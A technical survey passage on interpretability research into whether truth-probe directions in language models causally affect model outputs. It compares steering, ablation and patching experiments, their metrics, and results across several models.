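| No shift | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| CCS | 33.4 |
| Weights of the labelled probe | 34.8 |
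| Difference in means | 42.3 |

The CCS direction beat a random one by only about two points. As a reply to Farquhar and colleagues' critique, intervention therefore supports CCS, the method they criticized, much less than it supports the difference in means, which needs labels. Li and colleagues say only that models "may" have an internal representation of how likely something is to be true, and they do not claim to understand how the shift affects the model's representations.

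Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, turn the weak form into five criteria, four of which are relevant here. A probe should correctly classify new statements of the kind it was trained on (correlation) and statements on other topics (generalization). Steering the model along the probe's direction should change the model's output (manipulation) and should mainly affect the words that determine whether the statement is true (locality).

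They tested the last two together by cutting a sentence off before its decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in", and steering the model at that point. They then compared the change in the log probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", with the change for a random continuation of the same length, and counted only the extra effect on the correct one. This comparison matters for premise 3 because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow.

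They ran the test on 16 models and three datasets, and measured the extra effect relative to the noise in the results. Their own probe scored 0.439. An earlier probe called TTPD, which Bürger and colleagues designed to separate truth from whether a sentence is negated, scored 0.411. But TTPD had failed the correlation and generalization criteria, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that its direction is causally relevant but noisy. The strong form would rate the two probes as nearly equal. (The accuracy test was somewhat hard on TTPD. Probes also had to recognize statements about invented places and drugs as neither true nor false, and TTPD's training covered only true and false statements.)

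Difference in means came last in this test, with 0.155, although it had done best in Li and colleagues' experiments and usually did best in Marks and Tegmark's. The reason may be where the intervention takes place. Marks and Tegmark steer at the end of a complete statement, whereas this test steers at the end of an unfinished one. "The city of Riga is in" isn't yet true or false, so a direction that represents the truth of a finished statement might have little effect there. If so, whether premise 3 holds for a direction depends on where the experimenter intervenes.

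*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly combines the two kinds of evidence. It reports that most of the directions specific to one domain of truthfulness both predict truth and are causally used by the model. The interventions seem to have made the model more confident in answers it already had right, rather than correcting wrong ones. This is a weaker sense of "changing the model's answers" than premise 3 suggests. The domain-specific directions also steered the model better than the general one, and the paper concludes that a general direction may be enough for monitoring a model but not for reliably changing its behaviour.

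Bao and colleagues, who defended truth directions using evidence of transfer, say they haven't examined whether models use the information their probes find. They refer readers to Marks and Tegmark on this causal question. They also concede that "truth" is an idealized concept that their probes may not measure.

Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, still treated accuracy as the main test because he wanted the method to find a direction that gives correct answers. He agreed with Roger that nobody knew yet whether the feature CCS finds corresponds to a model's beliefs, and added that he doubted current models have beliefs in any deep sense. He didn't make the causal reply. He also agreed that CCS is ill-suited to ablation experiments, and thought labelled linear probes probably were too.

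### The causal tests came before the critique

Li and colleagues published their experiment in June 2023, and Marks and Tegmark published theirs in October, both before Farquhar and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 15 December 2023. Neither causal study can therefore have been a reply to the theorems or to the experiments with "Banana" and Alice. Li and colleagues wanted to make models more truthful, and Marks and Tegmark were responding to failures of generalization. The argument in four premises is a reconstruction that uses their results to answer a later objection.

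The two earlier studies predate Farquhar and colleagues' work, so their experiments weren't designed to answer it. To answer it directly, researchers would plant a distractor in the training text, let the probe learn it, and then check whether steering along the resulting direction leaves the model's true/false answers unchanged. Neither study did this. The closest control is Marks and Tegmark's direction for probable text, and steering along it did change the answers.

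### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it is older than truth probes. Belinkov discusses it in terms of correlation and causation, and says that early probing research largely assumed that models use the information probes find. Some researchers thought that keeping the probe simple would be enough to ensure this. On this view, a linear probe reveals features that the network itself uses, while a more complex one may infer features that the network doesn't use.

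The evidence Belinkov collects is mixed. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found that the features a probe read best were not always the ones that mattered when they trained the model further on the same task. But Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the easier a property was to extract, the more the model's predictions agreed with it. So a probe's success can be some evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, but it isn't reliable, which is a reason to prefer the weak form of the reply to the strong one.

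Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed amnesic probing, a direct test of whether a model relies on a property. They ablated grammatical properties such as parts of speech, removing them from the model's representations, and measured how much its predictions changed. The predictions should get worse if the model had relied on the property. Defenders of truth probes apply the same reasoning to truth, though Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark steer the model instead of ablating the property.

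### Two different quantities

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the distinction in the language of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They ask researchers to name the exact quantity a claim is about, which statisticians call the estimand. A probe measures an association. Writing $h$ for the activation, the question is whether knowing $h$ changes the probability that the statement is true:

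$$P(\text{statement is true} \mid h) \neq P(\text{statement is true})$$

Steering measures the effect of an intervention. Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push:

$$P(\text{model answers "TRUE"} \mid do(h := h + \alpha v)) \neq P(\text{model answers "TRUE"})$$

The $do$ means that the experimenter sets the activation instead of letting the text determine it. For truth probes, the two quantities also concern different events, since one is about whether the statement is true and the other is about what the model says.

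A toy model shows that a probe can pass either test, classification accuracy or causal intervention, and fail the other. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. The first two are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the third is always 0. Later layers add only the second and third numbers, and the model answers "TRUE" if the sum is positive. A probe that reads the second number passes both tests, because it is always right and changing that number can change the answer. A probe that reads the first number is also always right, but changing that number has no effect on the answer. A probe that reads the third number can do no better than chance, because the number never varies, yet adding 2 to it turns every "FALSE" into "TRUE".

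Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has associations at the bottom, interventions in the middle, and counterfactual questions about particular cases at the top. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the next rung up. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

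The reply on behalf of truth probes avoids the most common of these mistakes, because it uses an intervention to support a claim about use. But the evidence still doesn't justify the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. In a case study on steering, Joshi and colleagues argue that a vector that reliably shifts a model's behaviour is a control handle, and that this doesn't yet show that the model represents the corresponding concept. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work just as well, and adding the vector may change behaviour through a pathway that plays no part in the model's normal processing.

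Successful steering also does not show that the model's ordinary answers depend on the direction, since another pathway might produce the same answers without it. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether changing a component is enough to produce the behaviour and whether disrupting that component removes the behaviour. To show that a direction represents a concept, they would also want its effect to carry over to other kinds of text, be specific to that concept, and ideally combine with the rest of the model's computation as the concept should.

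## How is a truth direction tested by intervention, and what did the tests find?

Researchers push a model's activations along a direction (steering) to test whether this is enough to change the model's answers, and remove the direction (ablation) to test whether the model needs it. The answers can change for reasons unrelated to truth, so a convincing experiment also needs controls.

### Steering, ablation and patching

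For an activation $h$ and a direction $d$, steering gives

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model is steered, and a negative $\alpha$ steers it in the opposite direction. If steering towards "true" makes the model accept false statements, then moving along $d$ is sufficient to change the answer. But the model's answers without steering may not depend on $d$, as with the third number in the earlier toy model.

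With $\hat d$ as the direction scaled to length one, ablation gives

$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

For the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so ablation subtracts 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (1.76, −1.32, 0.5). If the model can then no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, the direction was necessary for doing so. In the toy model, ablating the third number would change nothing because it is already 0, while ablating the second would make the sum 0 for both true and false statements.

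Ablation can understate or overstate how much a model relies on a direction. The model may hold the same information along another direction or at another token, so its answers can stay the same even when ablation removes something it normally uses. Ablation can also change the answers too much, because zero isn't always a neutral value. If true statements lie at 5 along the direction and false ones at 3, ablation moves them all to 0, past the false ones, and this strong push might make the model answer "FALSE" to everything.

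Patching copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another:

$$h(x) \leftarrow h(x_{\text{source}})$$

The new activation comes from real text, whereas steering can produce activations that no text would. But patching transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that point. It can show that a particular token and layer matter for the answer, without showing which feature matters there. A narrower version swaps only the component along one direction:

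$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d + (\hat d \cdot h_{\text{source}})\,\hat d$$

### Completeness, selectivity and controls

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which an intervention can be imperfect. An intervention is incomplete if it only partly changes the model's representation of the property it targets, so its effect may be small even if the model relies on that property. It is unselective if it also changes the representation of other properties, one of which may be responsible for the effect.

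Canby and colleagues measured both on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, using grammar instead of truth. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The intervention should change BERT's representation of the subject, "boy", from singular to plural without changing its representation of the nearby noun, "keys". To check this, they trained separate classifiers, called validation probes, on data they had not used for the intervention.

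Suppose that after the intervention a validation probe gives "plural subject" a probability of 0.9. The ideal is 1, so completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that a second probe's probability that the nearby noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a drop of 0.3. The largest possible change from 0.8 is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625.

In BERT's last layer, the best method was a linear one that moves activations to the other side of a probe's boundary. It reached a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Two methods that remove a property, as ablation does, were about as selective (0.78) but scored only 0.33 and 0.30 on completeness. Stronger interventions generally gained completeness but lost selectivity. Canby and colleagues think removal does badly because it produces activations that don't occur naturally. Every subject in their sentences is singular or plural, so the validation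 probes were not trained on any activation that was neither.

This method checks an intervention with classifiers, which may have learned something other than the intended property. A validation probe that tracked common belief instead of truth would give a high completeness score to an intervention on common belief. Canby and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing training sentences in which their two properties were statistically independent. This is harder for truth and common belief, because researchers need statements whose truth they can label with confidence.

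Researchers should also compare the truth direction's effect on the model's output with the effect of random directions of equal length. They should test a range of intervention strengths, since a genuine effect should grow with strength and reverse when the sign is reversed. Very strong interventions can make a model write nonsense, which also stops it from giving its usual answers. Measuring how much the intervention changes the model's predictions on unrelated text helps to detect this problem. The test statements should not have been used to find the direction, and should preferably cover other topics.

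### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues' experiment started from a discrepancy. On TruthfulQA, probes on LLaMA-7B's activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and the probe on the best attention head reached 83.3%. They wanted to make the model use this information when it answered. For each chosen head, they replaced the output $a$ with

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

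where $\theta$ is the truth direction for that head and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. They repeated this for every token of the answer. In the main experiment they shifted 48 heads with $\alpha = 15$.

As the intervention grew stronger, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose, then fell because the model increasingly replied "I have no comment". The same trade-off appears in Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Its share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, and its combined score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of truthful answers gives the implied share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84%. Declining to answer may therefore explain some of the gain in truthfulness, but not most of it.

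Li and colleagues also measured the side effects on ordinary web text using the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. The difference in means was the most effective direction, but it also changed these probabilities the most, with a divergence of 0.27 at its best dose, compared with 0.06 for both the CCS direction and the probe weights. A random direction at the same $\alpha$ as the difference in means had a divergence of 0.02. But $\alpha$ multiplies the standard deviation along each direction, so the same $\alpha$ can produce pushes of different lengths, which makes the random direction an imperfect control.

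Without retuning, the shift also raised accuracy on multiple-choice versions of other question sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. This makes it unlikely that the directions only fitted peculiarities of TruthfulQA. It doesn't show that the model had stored these facts as true, since a general tendency towards more careful answers could also raise accuracy.

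### Marks and Tegmark's experiment, step by step

Marks and Tegmark tested whether they could make a model treat a false statement as true. They first used patching to decide where to intervene. One prompt contained two labelled statements, about Tokyo and Hanoi, followed by the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and the words "This statement is:". They copied activations into this prompt from a second one, which replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" to make the claim true.

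In LLaMA-2-13B, activations affected the model's answer in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The activations at the end of the prompt already encode the answer word, and those at the name probably encode which city it is. Marks and Tegmark therefore chose the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but isn't yet about to answer.

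The steering experiment then had five steps:

1. Train a probe on plain statements about one subject, such as cities, and take its direction $\theta$.
2. Scale $\theta$ so that adding it to the average false activation gives the same probe score as the average true activation.
3. Give the model a prompt with two labelled statements about the meaning of Spanish words, one "FALSE" and one "TRUE", and then an unlabelled statement of the same kind.
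4. If that statement is false, add $\theta$ to the chosen activations at its last word and full stop. If it is true, subtract $\theta$.
5. Record the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and average this difference over the statements.

Write $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ for the average difference on true and false statements without intervention, and $PD^-_*$ for the average on false statements after adding $\theta$. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap that the intervention closes:

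$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

For the reverse experiment, true statements start at $PD^+$ and the numerator and denominator change accordingly:

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}$$

Suppose the average is −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, a gap of 1.6. If steering moves the false statements to +0.56, the NIE is (0.56 + 0.8)/1.6 = 0.85, and the model now calls false statements true almost as confidently as it does true statements. With an NIE of 0.13, the average would only rise from −0.8 to about −0.59, so the model would on the whole still answer "FALSE".

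Intermediate values are harder to interpret. If steering broke the model, making both "TRUE" and "FALSE" very improbable, the average difference would be close to 0 and the NIE would be 0.5. Breaking the model this way in both experiments would give two NIEs that add up to 1, whatever the starting gap. A direction that reverses the model's answers should therefore produce NIEs that total well above 1.

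The table gives the NIEs for the directions trained on true and false statements, on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
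| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
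| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

Probe accuracy did not predict the intervention results for the 13B model. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used. But the logistic regression direction closed 7% of the gap in one experiment and 13% in the other. Adding the "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the translations but their directions less effective. Adding negated statements to the city data increased the effect, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for the difference.

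The choice of method mattered much less on the 70B model. Steering with any of the directions made the model treat true statements as false almost completely, while the NIEs for making it treat false statements as true ranged from 0.54 to 0.81. A general drift towards "FALSE" under steering might contribute to this asymmetry, but the totals are too high for drift alone to explain it. The choice of where to steer is also less well supported in this model, because patching had pointed to the end of the statement for claims about cities but not for the translations used as test statements.

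The difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The scaling rule gives it some advantage, because the rule equalizes the probes' scores rather than the lengths of the vectors. In the earlier example with two numbers, the difference in means stays at (2, 0), which has a length of 2, while the logistic regression vector becomes (1, −1), which has a length of about 1.4. A vector in any other direction is scaled to cover only the part of the distance between the two averages that lies along that direction, so the difference in means is always the longest. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by searching for the best intervention strength for each direction separately. The difference in means still beat the probe weights by 7.5 points, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

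By the standards above, this experiment is strong on unseen data, since the test used a different topic and prompt format from the training. It is weaker on the other controls, because each direction was tested at only one strength and the baseline, the direction for probable text, also changed the answers.

### More than one direction

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tested whether several directions can change a model's answers independently. They asked five models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then searched for sets of up to five directions at right angles to each other. Any mixture of the directions in a set, with weights of zero or more, should also change the model's answers, and these mixtures form a cone.

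The search adjusts each direction to minimize a loss with three terms:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{ablate}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term is low when adding the direction to a false statement produces "Yes", and the second is low when ablating the direction from a true statement produces "No". The third penalizes changes in the model's responses to unrelated instructions. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the three terms.

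To score a cone, Yu and colleagues sampled 64 mixtures of its directions and measured the share of correctly answered statements that the model got wrong after ablation. With a single direction, this share was between 98.6% and 100% in all five models. With five directions, it was 100% in the 7B and 14B Qwen models and 97.3% in the 9B Gemma model, but only 65.3% in the 3B Qwen model and 27.1% in the 2B Gemma model. The larger models thus seem to have many directions along which an experimenter can reverse the answer. In the 9B Gemma model, the first direction in each cone was only weakly aligned with the difference in means (a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23, where 1 means the same direction), and the others were almost perpendicular to it.

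The interventions had small side effects: on 200 unrelated instructions, the average KL divergence ranged from 0.026 to 0.045, below the limit of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues had set. This is a useful check on coherence, but it doesn't replace a comparison with random directions. The search also favored directions that switched answers, so the high switching rates partly reflect that selection.

The two interventions also don't establish what the directions represent, because a direction for answering "Yes" would likewise make the model accept false statements when added and reject true ones when ablated. When Yu and colleagues let the models write any word, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". This is evidence against a direction tied to the English words "Yes" and "No", but it is consistent with a general tendency to agree or disagree.

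In another odd ablation result, removing any sampled mixture from the 7B Qwen model reversed every answer, although the cone's other four dimensions remained in place. If these held redundant copies of the truth value, the model should still have been able to answer correctly. Ablation may have pushed activations beyond those of ordinary false statements, which is the problem with zero described earlier.

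### Separating a truth effect from a general one

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test, described earlier, counts only the extra effect of steering on the correct continuation of an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Riga is in". They push once in each direction. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in log probability, $c$ for the correct continuation, $r$ for the random one, and + and − for the two pushes, the quantity of interest is

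$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^+ - \Delta_c^-) - (\Delta_r^+ - \Delta_r^-)$$

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Suppose the push towards truth raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.9 and that of the random word by 0.4, and the opposite push lowers them by 0.7 and 0.1. The effect on "Latvia" is 1.6 and the effect on the random word is 0.5, so the extra effect is 1.1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide this by the standard deviation of the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained. If that is 2.5, the score is 0.44, about the same as their own probe's. (They abbreviate the score as NIE too, for "normalized interaction effect", but it isn't a share of a gap and can't be compared with Marks and Tegmark's figures.)

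The scores rose with the dose, as expected if the directions have a real effect. But the score is an absolute value, so a direction could score just as highly if pushing towards truth made "Latvia" less likely instead of more likely. Even a direction with no systematic effect would score somewhat above zero because of noise. The scores are more useful for comparing directions than for judging the size of any one direction's effect.

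### A six-model test with random directions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in one experiment. They fitted a direction to the activations of correct and incorrect answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, then used it to steer six instruction-trained models as they answered the other 617. They tested 20 steering strengths between −5 and +5, and at the extremes the added vector was a quarter as long as the average activation. For comparison, they repeated the steering with a random direction and with one perpendicular to the truth direction.

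In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the most negative dose (−5) and 52% at the most positive (+5). The table gives each model's error rate at −5 minus its error rate at +5, in percentage points.

| Model | Truth direction | Random | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
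| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

For the two Qwen models, this is clear evidence that the choice of direction matters more than pushing alone. The evidence for Gemma is much weaker. Cho and colleagues measure specificity by subtracting the perpendicular direction's effect from the truth direction's, which gives Gemma 7.3 points, more than either of the larger Llama models. But most of this comes from the perpendicular direction making the answers worse. With 617 questions at each dose, a swing of 2.8 points is about one standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

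The effects are also small compared with Marks and Tegmark's. Even at the best dose, Qwen2-7B got about half the questions wrong. The tasks differ, since writing a correct answer to a misleading question requires more than choosing between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The scoring was also crude. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the dataset's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, so wording alone could change whether an answer counted as correct.

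They also report that erasing the direction was enough to reduce a probe's AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models, and conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correct answers. In Canby and colleagues' terms, this checks completeness. It confirms that the erasure removed what a linear probe could read, but doesn't test the model's behaviour. Showing that the model needs the direction would require running it on the erased activations and finding that its own answers got worse.

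The same applies to their estimate of how many dimensions the effect occupies. They swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers, as in the narrower form of patching, and found that swapping one to five dimensions worked best, depending on the model. The output they tried to flip was again a classifier's prediction, so steering is the only one of their three interventions that tests what the model writes. They tested steering only on TruthfulQA. When they moved probes trained on TruthfulQA to three other datasets, the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. They haven't tested whether the steering effect carries over any better.

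## Why do accurate probes often fail to change what a model says?

Marks and Tegmark's least effective truth direction came from a logistic regression probe that classified over 95% of the test statements correctly. One explanation is that the direction that best separates two groups of activations usually differs from the one that leads from one group to the other. The model may also barely respond to the probe's direction, or hold the same information elsewhere. The experiment itself may also be at fault, if it changes the activations too little or at the wrong layer.

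### The best classifier leans away from noise

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The average is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference in means is (2, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so a statement whose first number is high for its group tends to have a high second number too. The covariance matrix is

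$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A probe along the difference in means uses only the first number and labels a statement true if that number is above zero. It mislabels a true statement when noise lowers the number by more than one standard deviation. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probe is right 84% of the time.

A better probe uses the second number to estimate the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes the noise they share and leaves the two averages at +1 and −1. The remaining noise has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6. An error now takes a deviation of 1.67 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 95%. No other classifier does better here. For normally distributed groups with the same covariance, the best direction is the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference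 in means:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1.6\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Scaled to length one, this is (0.78, −0.62). A unit step along it moves the truth coordinate by only 0.78, compared with 1 for a unit step along the difference in means. The rest of the step lowers the second coordinate, which is the same on average for true and false statements.

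A 22% loss of effect is too small to explain a failed intervention, but a real activation has thousands of numbers, and a probe can use many of them to cancel noise. If it subtracted 0.8 times each of ten such numbers, a unit step along the probe's direction would move the truth coordinate by only $1/\sqrt{1 + 10 \times 0.64} \approx 0.37$.

This argument assumes that the model's later layers respond only to the truth coordinate, but they might also cancel noise. If they computed the first number minus 0.8 times the second, a unit step along the classifier's direction would change their result by 1.28, while a unit step along the difference in means would change it by only 1. The better classifier would then also be the better steering direction. Experiments are needed to determine which case a real model resembles.

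### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Earlier studies usually compared a trained probe with the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between these two ends:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{true} - \mu_{false})$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ determines how much the direction takes the noise into account. In the two-number example, $\lambda = 0$ gives (1, −0.8), $\lambda = 1$ gives (1, −0.4), and a very large $\lambda$ gives nearly the difference in means. With real data, $\lambda$ must be above zero because researchers have fewer examples than the activation has numbers, so the covariance matrix has no inverse.

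They used one layer, a little under halfway through the network, in each of three instruction-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested each direction as a probe by how well it separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They measured steering by how much pushing along the direction raised the log probability of the true answer relative to that of the most probable false answer. They set the strength of each push so that all directions had the same average effect on the model's predictions for 200 unrelated sentences. This prevents a direction from scoring higher just because its vector is longer, which was a concern with Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule.

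The probes worked best when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.97 for truthfulness. Steering worked best with a direction much closer to the difference in means. The table shows how much steering along the direction at the best $\lambda$ for probing raised the margin, as a share of the increase from steering along the difference in means. The predicted column assumes, as the geometric argument does, that only the part of the push along the difference in means has any effect.

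| Model | Best AUROC | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Measured, same wording for probe and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |

The geometric argument predicts the effect well for Qwen but overestimates it for Llama. It fails for Gemma, where the measured effect is twice the prediction, so pushing the activations off the line between the two averages must also have helped the true answers. The last column comes from a control experiment. In the main experiment, the steering prompts began with an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. When Sadeghi and Becker removed it, the difference in means lost two thirds of its effect in Gemma, and the more accurate direction then steered better.

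The difference in means isn't always the stronger of the two. The evidence supports a weaker claim well, that the direction that classifies best isn't the one that steers best. This was true in all three models with either wording, and also for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews. When the comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model, it held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and topic.

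The interventions were weak. Pushing along the difference in means raised the margin by 0.33 to 0.60 in the main experiment, which multiplies the odds of the true answer against its closest rival by 1.4 to 1.8. An increase this small may not change which answer the model ranks highest. Both the directions and the test questions came from TruthfulQA, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same directions would work on other statements.

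### Directions to which the model barely responds

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, start from the model's response to a push and ask what determines its size. For a small push $v$, they show that the change in the probability of a concept is approximately a product of three factors:

$$\Delta P \approx \underbrace{\sigma(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\text{corr}(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

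$Jv$ is the change the push causes in the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

Capacity measures how much the push changes the output overall. Responsiveness depends on how probable the concept is before the push. If the concept's tokens have a total probability $P$, this factor equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 for $P = 0.5$ and about 0.03 for $P = 0.001$. If the other two factors are unchanged, a push therefore has only about a sixteenth as much effect at the lower probability. Alignment is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours others, in which case steering "towards" the concept suppresses it.

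All three factors depend on the text and the position of the push. In one example, the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and the push is towards "green". The model is more than three times as sensitive to pushes at the last token as at earlier ones. But alignment at the last token is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", and pushing at "green" has about three times as much effect on the final answer as pushing at the last token.

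At a typical layer in the four models tested, the output responded mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions of an activation. Linear probes had 38% more capacity than random directions. The difference in means had 26% more capacity than the probes, which is a second reason why it tends to steer better.

They then trained what they call causal probes. For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on the training texts, counting effects on the next few tokens as well. They trained an ordinary linear probe but moved it back into the space of those 128 directions after every training step, so that it couldn't use information in directions that hardly affect the output.

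Causal probes were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones (90.4% compared with 93.8%) but steered better. A language model scored steering by judging whether the text expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The typical score improved by 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are large compared with the loss of accuracy, but they mostly bring the probes up to the level of the difference in means.

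The 50 concepts in these experiments include geographic locations and expressions of trust. A model can express such concepts by using particular words, and Shafran and Geva measure success by looking for those words. True statements don't share a particular vocabulary, so the percentages may not apply to truth probes.

Two probes can have nearly the same accuracy but very different effects in the same model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether the model would refuse a question or make up an answer. A probe on the activations just before the model's final rescaling step was 88.9% accurate, and one on the activations just after it was 89.4% accurate. Pushing the activations along the first probe's direction made 41% of the test responses open like a refusal, while pushing them the same distance along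 the second's made 92% do so.

### The features a probe weights most

A probe's direction is a sum of many parts, and the model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth direction into such parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 16,384 features.

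In one experiment, researchers applied the direction from Bürger and colleagues' TTPD probe at one layer of Gemma-2-9B while a prompt instructed the model to give false answers about simple facts. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers ranked features by how closely each aligns with the direction, then separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to a small change in the feature. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. They then ablated groups of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

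| Ablated | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as ablating those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so a smaller intervention can't explain why fewer answers changed.

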